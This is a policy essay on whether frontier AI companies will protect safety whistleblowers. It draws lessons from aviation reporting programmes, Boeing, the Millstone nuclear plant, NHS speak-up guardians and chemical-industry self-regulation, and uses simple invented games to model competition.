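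Pilots at American Airlines, Comair, US Airways and Delta all left their safety-reporting programmes for a time after disputes over how their airlines treated people who had reported. Delta's pilots stayed out for about two years. Leaving deprived the airlines of a source of safety information, so pilots didn't need to go to court to punish a company they thought had broken the agreement. Researchers at an AI company can't do this together unless they first have an agreement they can withdraw from.

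### Why the number of reports doesn't measure safety

NASA has received more than 2.3 million aviation safety reports since 1976, and now usually receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 260 from mechanics. That month it issued 36 safety alerts to organisations that could fix the problem.

These numbers show that people use the system, but not whether flying has become safer. Suppose pilots make 1,000 mistakes one year and report 20% of them. The next year they make 800 and report 40%. Reports rise from 200 to 320 even though mistakes have fallen by a fifth.

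A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which helps smaller operators run ASAPs, received fewer reports in 2025. It suggested that the cause might be the season, better safety, better training or lower participation by employees. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) describes lower participation as more likely, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

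NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. And because a report can save a pilot from a suspension, pilots have more reason to report mistakes that the FAA might punish than dangers that break no rule. The database is therefore useful for discovering hazards but unreliable for estimating how common they are.

The best argument for ASRS is the near miss before the TWA crash. If the first crew had been able to warn other airlines, the TWA crew might have known about the confusing clearance. NASA runs ASRS and has an interest in its success. It credits the system with contributing to later reforms, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against distractions during critical stages of flight, but admits that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

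Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from them. In 2009 the auditors found that the FAA was not analysing ASAP reports nationally, partly because airlines worried about protecting their data. They also saw the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude, recur quarter after quarter, and took this as a sign that the programmes concerned were ineffective. That may be too harsh, since an error can become much rarer and still be the most common one.

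### Boeing's reporting system

Boeing failed to earn its employees' trust even though its industry had good reporting programmes. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at companies that design and build large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews. It published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

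Boeing created a reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. The panel found that employees didn't trust its anonymity and didn't understand which of the company's several channels to use. They preferred to tell their managers, but the managers didn't consistently record these reports in the company's safety system. Employees who filed a report didn't consistently learn the outcome.

Boeing also let managers who decided pay and promotions investigate safety reports, including those about their own part of the organisation. The panel found that this made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation.

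More than 1,000 Boeing employees do some of the FAA's work for it, such as approving designs and inspecting parts. They have to be able to tell their employer that an aircraft doesn't meet the rules. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from pressure, and the panel agreed that this helped. But it found that Boeing could still punish them through their salaries or by ranking them lower when deciding whom to furlough. Some of these employees said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

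The panel did find that Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA had an ASAP in Washington state, but some of the company's other sites had none. It recommended an ASAP at every site, more independent investigations and better feedback. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, most of which were addressed to Boeing, according to the agency's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Boeing said it had taken important steps but had "more work to do", ABC 17 News reported in *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

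The review is strong evidence that a new hotline and a promise not to retaliate may change little if managers still control both the investigation and the employee's pay. It doesn't show that fear of reporting caused the crashes, which the panel wasn't asked to investigate, and it didn't compare Boeing with another manufacturer.

### Retaliation at the Millstone nuclear plant

Federal law already banned retaliation against American nuclear workers who raised safety concerns when the Millstone plant in Connecticut became notorious for mistreating them. The Labor Department could award a worker a remedy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could punish the company. Workers could report problems to their managers, to the company's own concerns programme or directly to the NRC.

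Many went to the NRC, which received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone. NRC reviewers took this as evidence that the company's own programme wasn't working. A large number of complaints to a regulator may mean that workers have given up on their employer, whereas frequent reports to NASA suggest that people trust the system.

The company knew about the problem because its internal studies had reached similar conclusions since 1991, including that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) reports that another study, in January 1996, found the concerns programme still ineffective. The regulator was slow too. A Connecticut state council was concerned that both the owner and the NRC had failed to respond properly to workers.

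In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to fix how it handled safety concerns before restarting any of Millstone's three reactors, and to hire an outside organisation, subject to the NRC's approval, to monitor the changes. The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed employees in 1997 and again in early 1998, checked the company's concerns programme, and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time. It could also pass an allegation to the NRC for a worker who didn't want to approach the company or the NRC directly.

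This was much stronger oversight than any AI company has accepted for its treatment of whistleblowers. Little Harbor's staff had free access to the site, and the company couldn't end the arrangement without the NRC's agreement. Apollo Research, by contrast, needs OpenAI's approval to talk to particular employees.

### How much did retaliation cost Millstone's owner?

The shutdown nearly bankrupted Northeast Utilities, the plant's owner, according to *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. But each reactor closed for a technical reason, so the whole loss can't be attributed to retaliation.

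The company shut down Unit 1 for planned refuelling in November 1995. The NRC then found possible violations in how the company refuelled the reactor and cooled its spent fuel. In February 1996 the company closed Unit 2 because debris could have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system. It closed Unit 3 the next month because some valves meant to seal off the reactor building didn't meet NRC requirements. The NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998) gives these dates and causes. In June 1996 the NRC ruled that none of the three units could restart without its permission.

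| Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Repairs and revenue lost during the shutdown | Technical faults, some of which had probably built up because workers were afraid to report them |
| A $2.1 million fine, then a record | The many safety problems |
| Separate fines | Individual acts of retaliation |
| Training, a new concerns programme and outside oversight | Retaliation and poor handling of reports |

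The dates suggest that other issues besides retaliation kept Unit 3 closed. The company had mostly finished its reforms for employees by January 1998, and the NRC's commissioners accepted on 19 May that these reforms supported a restart. They met again on 2 June to deal with other issues, according to NRC (1999). The reactor restarted that summer, more than two years after it closed. The company later restarted Unit 2 but closed Unit 1 permanently, as The Day's *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems* reports.

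Retaliation may still have caused much of the loss indirectly. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the owner, a contractor and NRC inspectors all concluded that the safety problems had accumulated because workers feared retaliation. If workers had felt safe reporting the problems as they arose, the company might have fixed them one at a time while the plant kept running. We can't tell how many it would have fixed, since its managers also had a record of not fixing problems they had identified.

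Millstone shows how fear can let faults accumulate, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much an AI company would save by protecting whistleblowers. The owner paid so much because a regulator could keep its reactors closed. No American agency licenses frontier AI models, so an AI company that ignored similar warnings could keep selling its product.

### The nuclear regulator's 1996 policy

Five months before the Millstone order, the NRC published its policy *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996). The NRC expected companies to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees can raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear. It also expected companies to review concerns promptly, deal with the most serious first and tell employees the result. Companies were also responsible for how their contractors treated staff.

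Retaliation was already illegal, and the policy added no new legal requirement. The NRC let companies decide whether they needed an ombudsman, a concerns programme or some other alternative to reporting through a manager. It suggested they consider their size, the hazards involved and how many allegations their staff had taken to the NRC.

Some commenters on the draft thought the NRC should simply enforce the existing ban on retaliation. Others called the draft's description of concerns programmes too prescriptive or questioned whether such programmes improved safety. One commenter argued that employers should be free to decide whether to use a "holding period", during which a worker who alleges retaliation keeps her pay while someone looks into the claim. Similar pay would make an AI company's promise more believable, but employers' discretion over it was already in dispute in the nuclear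 industry.

The NRC also deleted a statement that reporting a concern to it would not usually excuse workers from their duty to tell their employer, because the statement might have led workers who feared retaliation to tell nobody. It still expected workers normally to tell their employer before they contacted the NRC or at the same time.

Companies seem to have adopted concerns programmes widely even though the policy didn't require them. In The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), the chief nuclear officer of Millstone's later owner said that every nuclear plant has one. Four years earlier, the Union of Concerned Scientists had written only that some plants did. Even if he was right, the companies' decision was far from unprompted, because they knew that the NRC could fine them for retaliation and had kept Millstone closed until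 its owner changed.

### Freedom to Speak Up guardians in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) gave staff a person to talk to instead of relying on a hotline. After a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, the barrister Sir Robert Francis led a review of how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns. In 2015 he recommended that every NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other services, appoint someone to help these staff. The standard NHS contract has required trusts to have such a person, called a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, since 2016.

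A guardian listens to a worker's concern, takes it to someone who can act on it, and can go to the chief executive or the board if nobody does. The trust employs the guardian and pays for the time spent on the role, so the guardian is not a neutral recipient of reports, as NASA is. Guardians can't order a manager to fix a problem or stop retaliating. A worker who suffers retaliation has to rely on a separate employment law.

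The National Guardian's Office, which supported the guardians, built an index from staff survey questions, such as whether people felt secure raising concerns about unsafe care. Trusts with better ratings from the Care Quality Commission, the health inspectorate, tended to score higher on the index. The correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't show that guardians made hospitals safer.

Part of the link may exist because inspectors consider how well a trust listens to its staff when they rate its leadership. The survey and the inspection would then partly measure the same thing. Good managers could also produce both confident staff and safe wards, a problem that also affects the hotline studies. Every trust had to appoint a guardian, so researchers cannot compare them with similar trusts that had none. A better study would compare trusts that increased their guardians' time or authority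 at different dates, and would use injuries to patients instead of inspectors' ratings.

In July 2025, after a review found too many overlapping patient-safety bodies, the government announced that it would abolish the National Guardian's Office. It planned to keep the guardians in the trusts, but they would lose a national office devoted to their work. That loss may matter most to a guardian in dispute with her own employer.

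### Does frontier AI have the same conditions?

Four conditions probably helped aviation, though three industries are too few to show which of them mattered most.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | English hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | NASA | Little Harbor, at Millstone, by order of the regulator | None in the scheme, since the trust employs the guardian |
| Regulator that waives penalties | Yes, for honest mistakes | Not the NRC's method at Millstone, where it controlled the restart | Not part of the scheme |
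| Unions | They co-sign ASAPs | Not a party to the Millstone order | Present, but they don't run the scheme |
| Accidents that hurt every company | Yes | Yes | Much less |

Frontier AI has no neutral body like NASA to receive safety reports. California's Attorney General receives reports under SB 53 but also enforces the law, so a worker who took part in a breach has the same reason to hesitate that pilots had in 1975. A neutral body could collect reports from all the companies, remove the names and warn every developer about a new hazard.

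Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, though. Thousands of crews could have written a report about a confusing approach to an airport, but perhaps five people know that a particular test was skipped. The body might have to wait for several similar reports before publishing, or describe only the type of failure. It would also have to keep trade secrets confidential, which pilots' reports rarely contain.

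No AI regulator offers anything like the FAA's waiver. AI researchers don't need a licence, so a regulator can't protect their careers by agreeing not to suspend one. California could offer leniency to a company that disclosed a breach of SB 53 it had found through an internal report, but the law's penalties are too small for leniency to change a large company's behaviour.

Unions are also largely absent from frontier AI research. Researchers can pressure their employers with open letters such as "Pacing the Frontier", but signing a letter doesn't give them a seat on a committee that reviews safety reports. Even without a union, a company could offer a seat to a representative of an employee group, as the FAA's rules for ASAPs allow. Representation alone wouldn't be enough, though, since many Boeing staff distrusted the company's reporting system even though it had unions.

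AI companies share some of the damage from one another's accidents. After the Hugging Face breach, the calls for a slowdown covered the whole industry, not just OpenAI. The incentive to share warnings is probably weaker than in aviation, where airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports and a crash is impossible to hide. An AI company's part in an attack may never become known. A federal board investigated the TWA crash and discovered the earlier near miss. No American body is responsible for investigating every serious AI accident, and METR could examine the Hugging Face breach only because OpenAI cooperated.

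## Does competition push companies towards protection or away from it?

Competition pushes AI companies towards whistleblower protection if they mainly compete for researchers, and away from it if they mainly race to release models. The policies published so far don't show which pressure is stronger. Some companies may be willing to protect whistleblowers once a rival does, but not to go first. A joint agreement could solve that problem, but none of the agreements that AI companies signed or planned in 2026 is known to cover whistleblowers.

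### Two invented games

Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to adopt strong protection, such as rights that staff can enforce in court. The payoffs below are invented and measure how much better or worse off a company is than if neither adopted.

In the talent game, researchers prefer an employer that protects them. If only one company adopts protections, it wins recruits from its rival and gains 2, while the rival loses 4. If both adopt them, neither wins recruits from the other, and each loses 1 from providing the protection.

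| Talent game: payoff to one company | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts | 2 | −1 |
| It doesn't adopt | 0 | −4 |

Whatever its rival does, the company does better by adopting protections. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't adopt them, and −1 instead of −4 if the rival does. Both therefore adopt and end up with −1, which is worse for them than the 0 they would each get if neither had adopted, but their staff are better protected.

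In the delay game, customers go to whichever company releases its model first. A company that adopts whistleblower protections alone hears about more faults and stops to fix them, so it loses 3 while its rival gains 2. If both adopt them, they slow down equally, and each gains 1 from catching faults early.

| Delay game: payoff to one company | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts | −3 | 1 |
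| It doesn't adopt | 0 | 2 |

Now the company does better by not adopting protections, whatever its rival does. Neither company adopts them and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted them. The −3 is a first-mover disadvantage.

Real companies compete for both staff and customers. If the talent game counts for 40% of a company's payoff and the delay game for 60%, the numbers become:

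| Mixed game: payoff to one company | Rival doesn't adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts | −1 | 0.2 |
| It doesn't adopt | 0 | −0.4 |

A company's best choice now depends on whether its rival has adopted protection. Going first leaves a company worse off by 1, but following a rival that has already adopted leaves it better off. The same pattern appears whenever talent counts for between 25% and 60% of the total. Two companies in this position could go for years without protection, then both adopt it soon after a scandal or a law pushes one of them to do so.

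### Which game are AI companies in?

Several observations would help to tell the talent game from the delay game.

| What to watch | If talent matters most | If delay matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals of a company that adopts alone | They copy it quickly | They hold back, and the adopter may retreat |
| Researchers choosing between offers | Many take the better-protected job | Few care about the difference |
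| Releases at the company that adopts | Reports rarely hold them up | Reports hold them up, and customers leave |
| A proposed law that would bind everyone | A lone adopter opposes it, because its payoff would fall from 2 to −1 | A lone adopter supports it, because its payoff would rise from −3 to 1 |

Nobody has published evidence on how researchers choose between job offers or on releases delayed by internal reports. The only evidence left is the order in which companies published their whistleblowing policies and their attitude to legislation.

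The order in which OpenAI and Anthropic published their whistleblowing policies only weakly supports the idea that companies use protection to compete for talent. OpenAI published first, in October 2024, and Anthropic followed 14 months later with a narrower policy. If researchers had been choosing employers on this basis, Anthropic should have moved faster. OpenAI published a much longer policy only a month after Anthropic's, and The Information presented it as outdoing its rival. That looks more like competition over reputation, though California's new law could also explain the timing.

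The Information also suggested that OpenAI's update could put pressure on other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full policies by January 2026, 15 months after OpenAI published its first. Google's case is the hardest to explain with the talent game, because it claimed strong internal protections in the Future of Life Institute's survey. A company can't attract recruits with a policy they can't read, so Google either expects few of them to care or sees some drawback to publishing.

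A company's own history with whistleblowers may matter more than its rivals' policies. Transformer points out that whistleblowers had already embarrassed Alphabet and Meta in the press. Executives with that experience may think a whistleblower policy would encourage leaks, whatever OpenAI does.

The delay game is harder to test, because publishing a policy doesn't delay anything. A better test is whether companies give staff rights they can enforce in court or let them appeal to the board, since those protections might stop managers from ignoring an inconvenient report. No frontier AI company is known to have done either. The delay game predicts this, but companies could also be holding back to avoid lawsuits or because they doubt that anyone would reward them.

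Companies' positions on legislation are equally ambiguous. Anthropic wanted narrower whistleblower clauses in California's 2024 bill and endorsed the 2025 law, but both bills contained much else that it cared about. A company's position on a bill only about whistleblowers, such as the one before Congress, would be much more informative.

Companies may also face different competitive pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic recruit from each other and from the same group of researchers who worry about safety, so each has reason to watch the other's promises to whistleblowers. A company that attracts people mainly with pay or computing power would lose less by ignoring those promises.

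### Adopting protection to head off a law

A company may also protect whistleblowers because it fears legislation. Voluntary protection can make a law seem less urgent, and a company may prefer a policy it can rewrite itself over a statute.

Suppose five AI companies each face a 50% chance of a law that would cost each of them 10, so each has an expected cost of 5. If all five adopt a voluntary policy at a cost of 3 each, legislators lose interest and the chance of the law falls to 10%. Each company's expected cost is then 3 for the policy plus 1 for the remaining risk, or 4 in total, which is less than the 5 it faced without the policy.

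Each company would still rather have the others adopt a policy than adopt one itself. If every adoption contributes equally, one company's policy lowers the chance of a law by 8 percentage points, which is worth only 0.8 to that company, less than the 3 it would give up by adopting. A company whose scandal had prompted the bill might adopt one anyway, because its policy could do far more to calm legislators, but it would need to lower the chance by more than 30 points.

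OpenAI was closest to that position in 2024. It published its first policy in October, two months after two members of Congress questioned whether the federal government should intervene. No public document shows that OpenAI did this to prevent legislation. If that was the aim, it failed, because senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and California passed SB 53 that September.

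A company's policy can also influence what a law contains. Legislators can copy a system that already works, which helps the company that designed it. But a generous policy can weaken the industry's objections to a broader law. OpenAI's 2026 policy covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, so the company would find it awkward to tell Congress that protecting contractors is unworkable. Companies that want a narrow law therefore have a reason to promise little in public, even if they treat their staff well.

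### When a law suits a company that has already adopted

In the delay game, a law that forces the rival to adopt protections too turns the early adopter's loss of 3 into a gain of 1. The early adopter may campaign for the law out of self-interest, and the public may still benefit. In the talent game, the same law would remove the early adopter's recruiting advantage, so a company that advertises its protections but opposes making them compulsory may be trying to keep that advantage.

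A law can also suit a large company because much of the cost of complying is the same at any size. The hypothetical $5 million protection programme would take 0.025% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $20 billion, but 1% if it were $500 million. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring an anonymous internal process only from developers with revenue above $500 million.

American officials watch for this kind of advantage. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that he warned it could look like "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors. His suspicion is reasonable for expensive testing requirements,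 but a ban on retaliation puts little burden on a small company that has no wish to retaliate.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Companies in the delay game could agree among themselves to adopt protections. The American chemical industry tried something similar for pollution and safety after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of chemical companies.

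AI companies have a similar motive. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have taken on this role only in industries that citizens and governments regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. In such industries, one company's accident can lead to regulation of every company.

Lenox identifies three weaknesses in such codes. Adverse selection means the worst companies have the most to gain from joining, because membership improves their image. Moral hazard means members may stop trying once they have joined. Free riding means companies can benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing their share. A whistleblowing code could easily suffer from all three. For example, an AI company that punished dissent would want to join so that it looked as good as companies that didn't.

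King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used Responsible Care to test two opposing predictions about self-regulation. Supporters expected shared norms and peer pressure to raise members' standards even without punishment. Critics expected members to take the credit while neglecting the work. The results favoured the critics. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful industry programme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

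In the delay game, once both companies have promised to adopt, either can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by quietly breaking the promise. A penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation. If outsiders caught only half of the breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 2. The expected penalty would have to exceed 3 to persuade a company to adopt before it knew what its rival would do.

Whistleblower protection would probably be harder to police than pollution. American chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions, so researchers can compare companies that have joined a voluntary code with those that haven't. AI companies don't have to report how many whistleblowers they dismiss, and even if they did, outsiders couldn't tell which dismissals were retaliation.

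Responsible Care later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry replied to the research by pointing to a modernised management system, a mandatory security programme with third-party checks, and the scheme's recognition by a world summit in Johannesburg. Lenox agreed that the chemical industry as a whole had become cleaner, but gave most of the credit to public pressure and greater efficiency.

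In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective codes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. A voluntary whistleblowing code might therefore work best while Congress was seriously considering a law. If the code made the law seem unnecessary, companies would lose one of their main reasons to follow the code.

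### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. None of its commitments concerns whistleblowers. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces most of the one-page text, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

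- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The committee could be a useful place for whistleblowers to report, since it is supposed to be independent of management. But under the accord, it hears from auditors and the teams that operate the controls, not from individual employees. If the engineer's own team reported to the committee, the committee would hear about the explosives test from the people who skipped it.

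The accord also lacks the sanctions that King and Lenox found important. It sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and creates no certification process, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. If a company did add whistleblower protection to its controls, the accord would not stop it from dropping that protection when a rival pulled ahead.

Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, which would make it a voluntary measure meant to forestall a law. The accord's text is less hostile to legislation than that suggests, since it includes the statement that it "may make sense to codify" the four layers later. If Congress codified only those layers, the resulting law would still contain nothing about whistleblowers.

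The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Getting Meta and xAI to sign was an achievement, since neither had published a full whistleblowing policy and both compete with the companies that had, though it is easier to get companies to sign an agreement they can break without penalty.

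### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a joint organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder. He proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. The companies gave up on federal oversight after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

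The reported plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body don't mention whistleblowers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what powers it would have to enforce these standards.

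Incident reporting differs from whistleblower protection because it begins with the company. Usually, executives learn of an accident and decide whether it meets the threshold for a report. A whistleblower is most useful when executives would rather not know about a problem, or when nothing has gone wrong yet. Altman told a conference in September that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Accident reporting would not cover a skipped test that has harmed nobody.

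The body could still take up the subject later. Another of its planned tasks is to clarify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. A published promise not to retaliate could count as one of those commitments. The body could then require members to let a certified auditor examine every dismissal that occurs within a year of an internal report, and fine or expel any company that refused. That would provide the outside checks and sanctions that Responsible Care lacked at first.

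The same article reports that the working group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though their models might qualify later. In the delay game, a company outside the agreement gains 2 when the members adopt. Members would be less willing to accept a burdensome whistleblower rule if Meta could ignore it.

Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea. He has also argued, Fladgate reports, that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. Altman wants companies to coordinate so that they have enough time to work safely, a view that a company in the delay game would share. Both were talking about the speed of development, but their disagreement suggests that executives differ on how much their rivals constrain them.

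Smaller companies object for a different reason. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Coordination also carries legal risks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement to give staff more protection should be easier to defend than an agreement to release models more slowly, because it doesn't directly restrict what customers can buy. An agreement to offer staff no protection would spare companies from having to compete for talent by offering it, but it would invite antitrust suits.

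Two later international initiatives don't appear to cover whistleblower protection. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports commitments on independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when they go wrong, but none on whistleblowers. In December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that, under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but it mentions no protection for staff.

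### Stock-market listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* OpenAI has been preparing its own listing.

Listing on a stock exchange raises the legal minimum for protecting whistleblowers. Sarbanes-Oxley now covers Anthropic's staff, so protecting those who report that the company has misled investors is no longer voluntary. The law can also protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no safety law, if the employee reasonably believes that hiding it from investors breaks disclosure rules. It does not protect reports of a lawful danger that the company has properly disclosed.

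Once a company is listed, public allegations can also immediately lower its share price. Researchers found that shares fell by 2.8% after employees publicly accused companies of financial misdeeds. The same fall at Anthropic would cost its owners about $42 billion. Allegations about safety might move the price much less, or much more if they led to regulation. An executive who watches the share price could respond by fixing problems early or by working harder to stop people from talking.

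Delay may also become more expensive. Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next. If that is right, a release that slips by a month also delays the models after it, and rivals gain more than a month's sales. Investors who compare the company's growth with OpenAI's every quarter will add to the pressure to release on time. In the mixed game, this makes delay matter more relative to talent.

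Competition for staff could also intensify. Employees of a listed company can sell their shares once any initial restrictions end, which is hard to do at a private company. They then have less to lose by leaving or criticising the company, so it has to give them better reasons to stay and report problems internally.

Anthropic may have more to lose than most AI companies. The day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Enforceable whistleblower rights would answer that charge better than another statement of principles, because staff could then contradict the company without risking their jobs.

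### Rivals in other countries

Foreign rivals can make a domestic agreement less attractive. Suppose two American companies in the delay game both adopt, but a foreign company that never adopts takes sales worth 1.5 from each of them. Each American company's payoff falls from 1 to −0.5, so neither wants the agreement or an American law that would impose it.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored almost nothing for their whistleblowing policies in the Future of Life Institute's analysis, and neither SB 53 nor the bill before Congress would do much to change how they treat staff in China. Chinese developers also put little pressure on American companies to offer better protection, unless many researchers are willing to move between the two countries.

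But this is a weaker argument against whistleblower protection than against a deliberate slowdown. A slowdown delays every model, while protection delays a release only when someone reports a problem and managers decide it is worth fixing. Running the engineer's explosives test might take a few days. If a company's lead is too small to allow that delay, staying silent won't preserve the lead for long.

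European rivals don't have the advantage of weaker rules, since Mistral has to meet the EU's broader whistleblower directive. A US company that matched the directive's terms would give its American staff no more protection than the law already requires for many of their counterparts in Paris.
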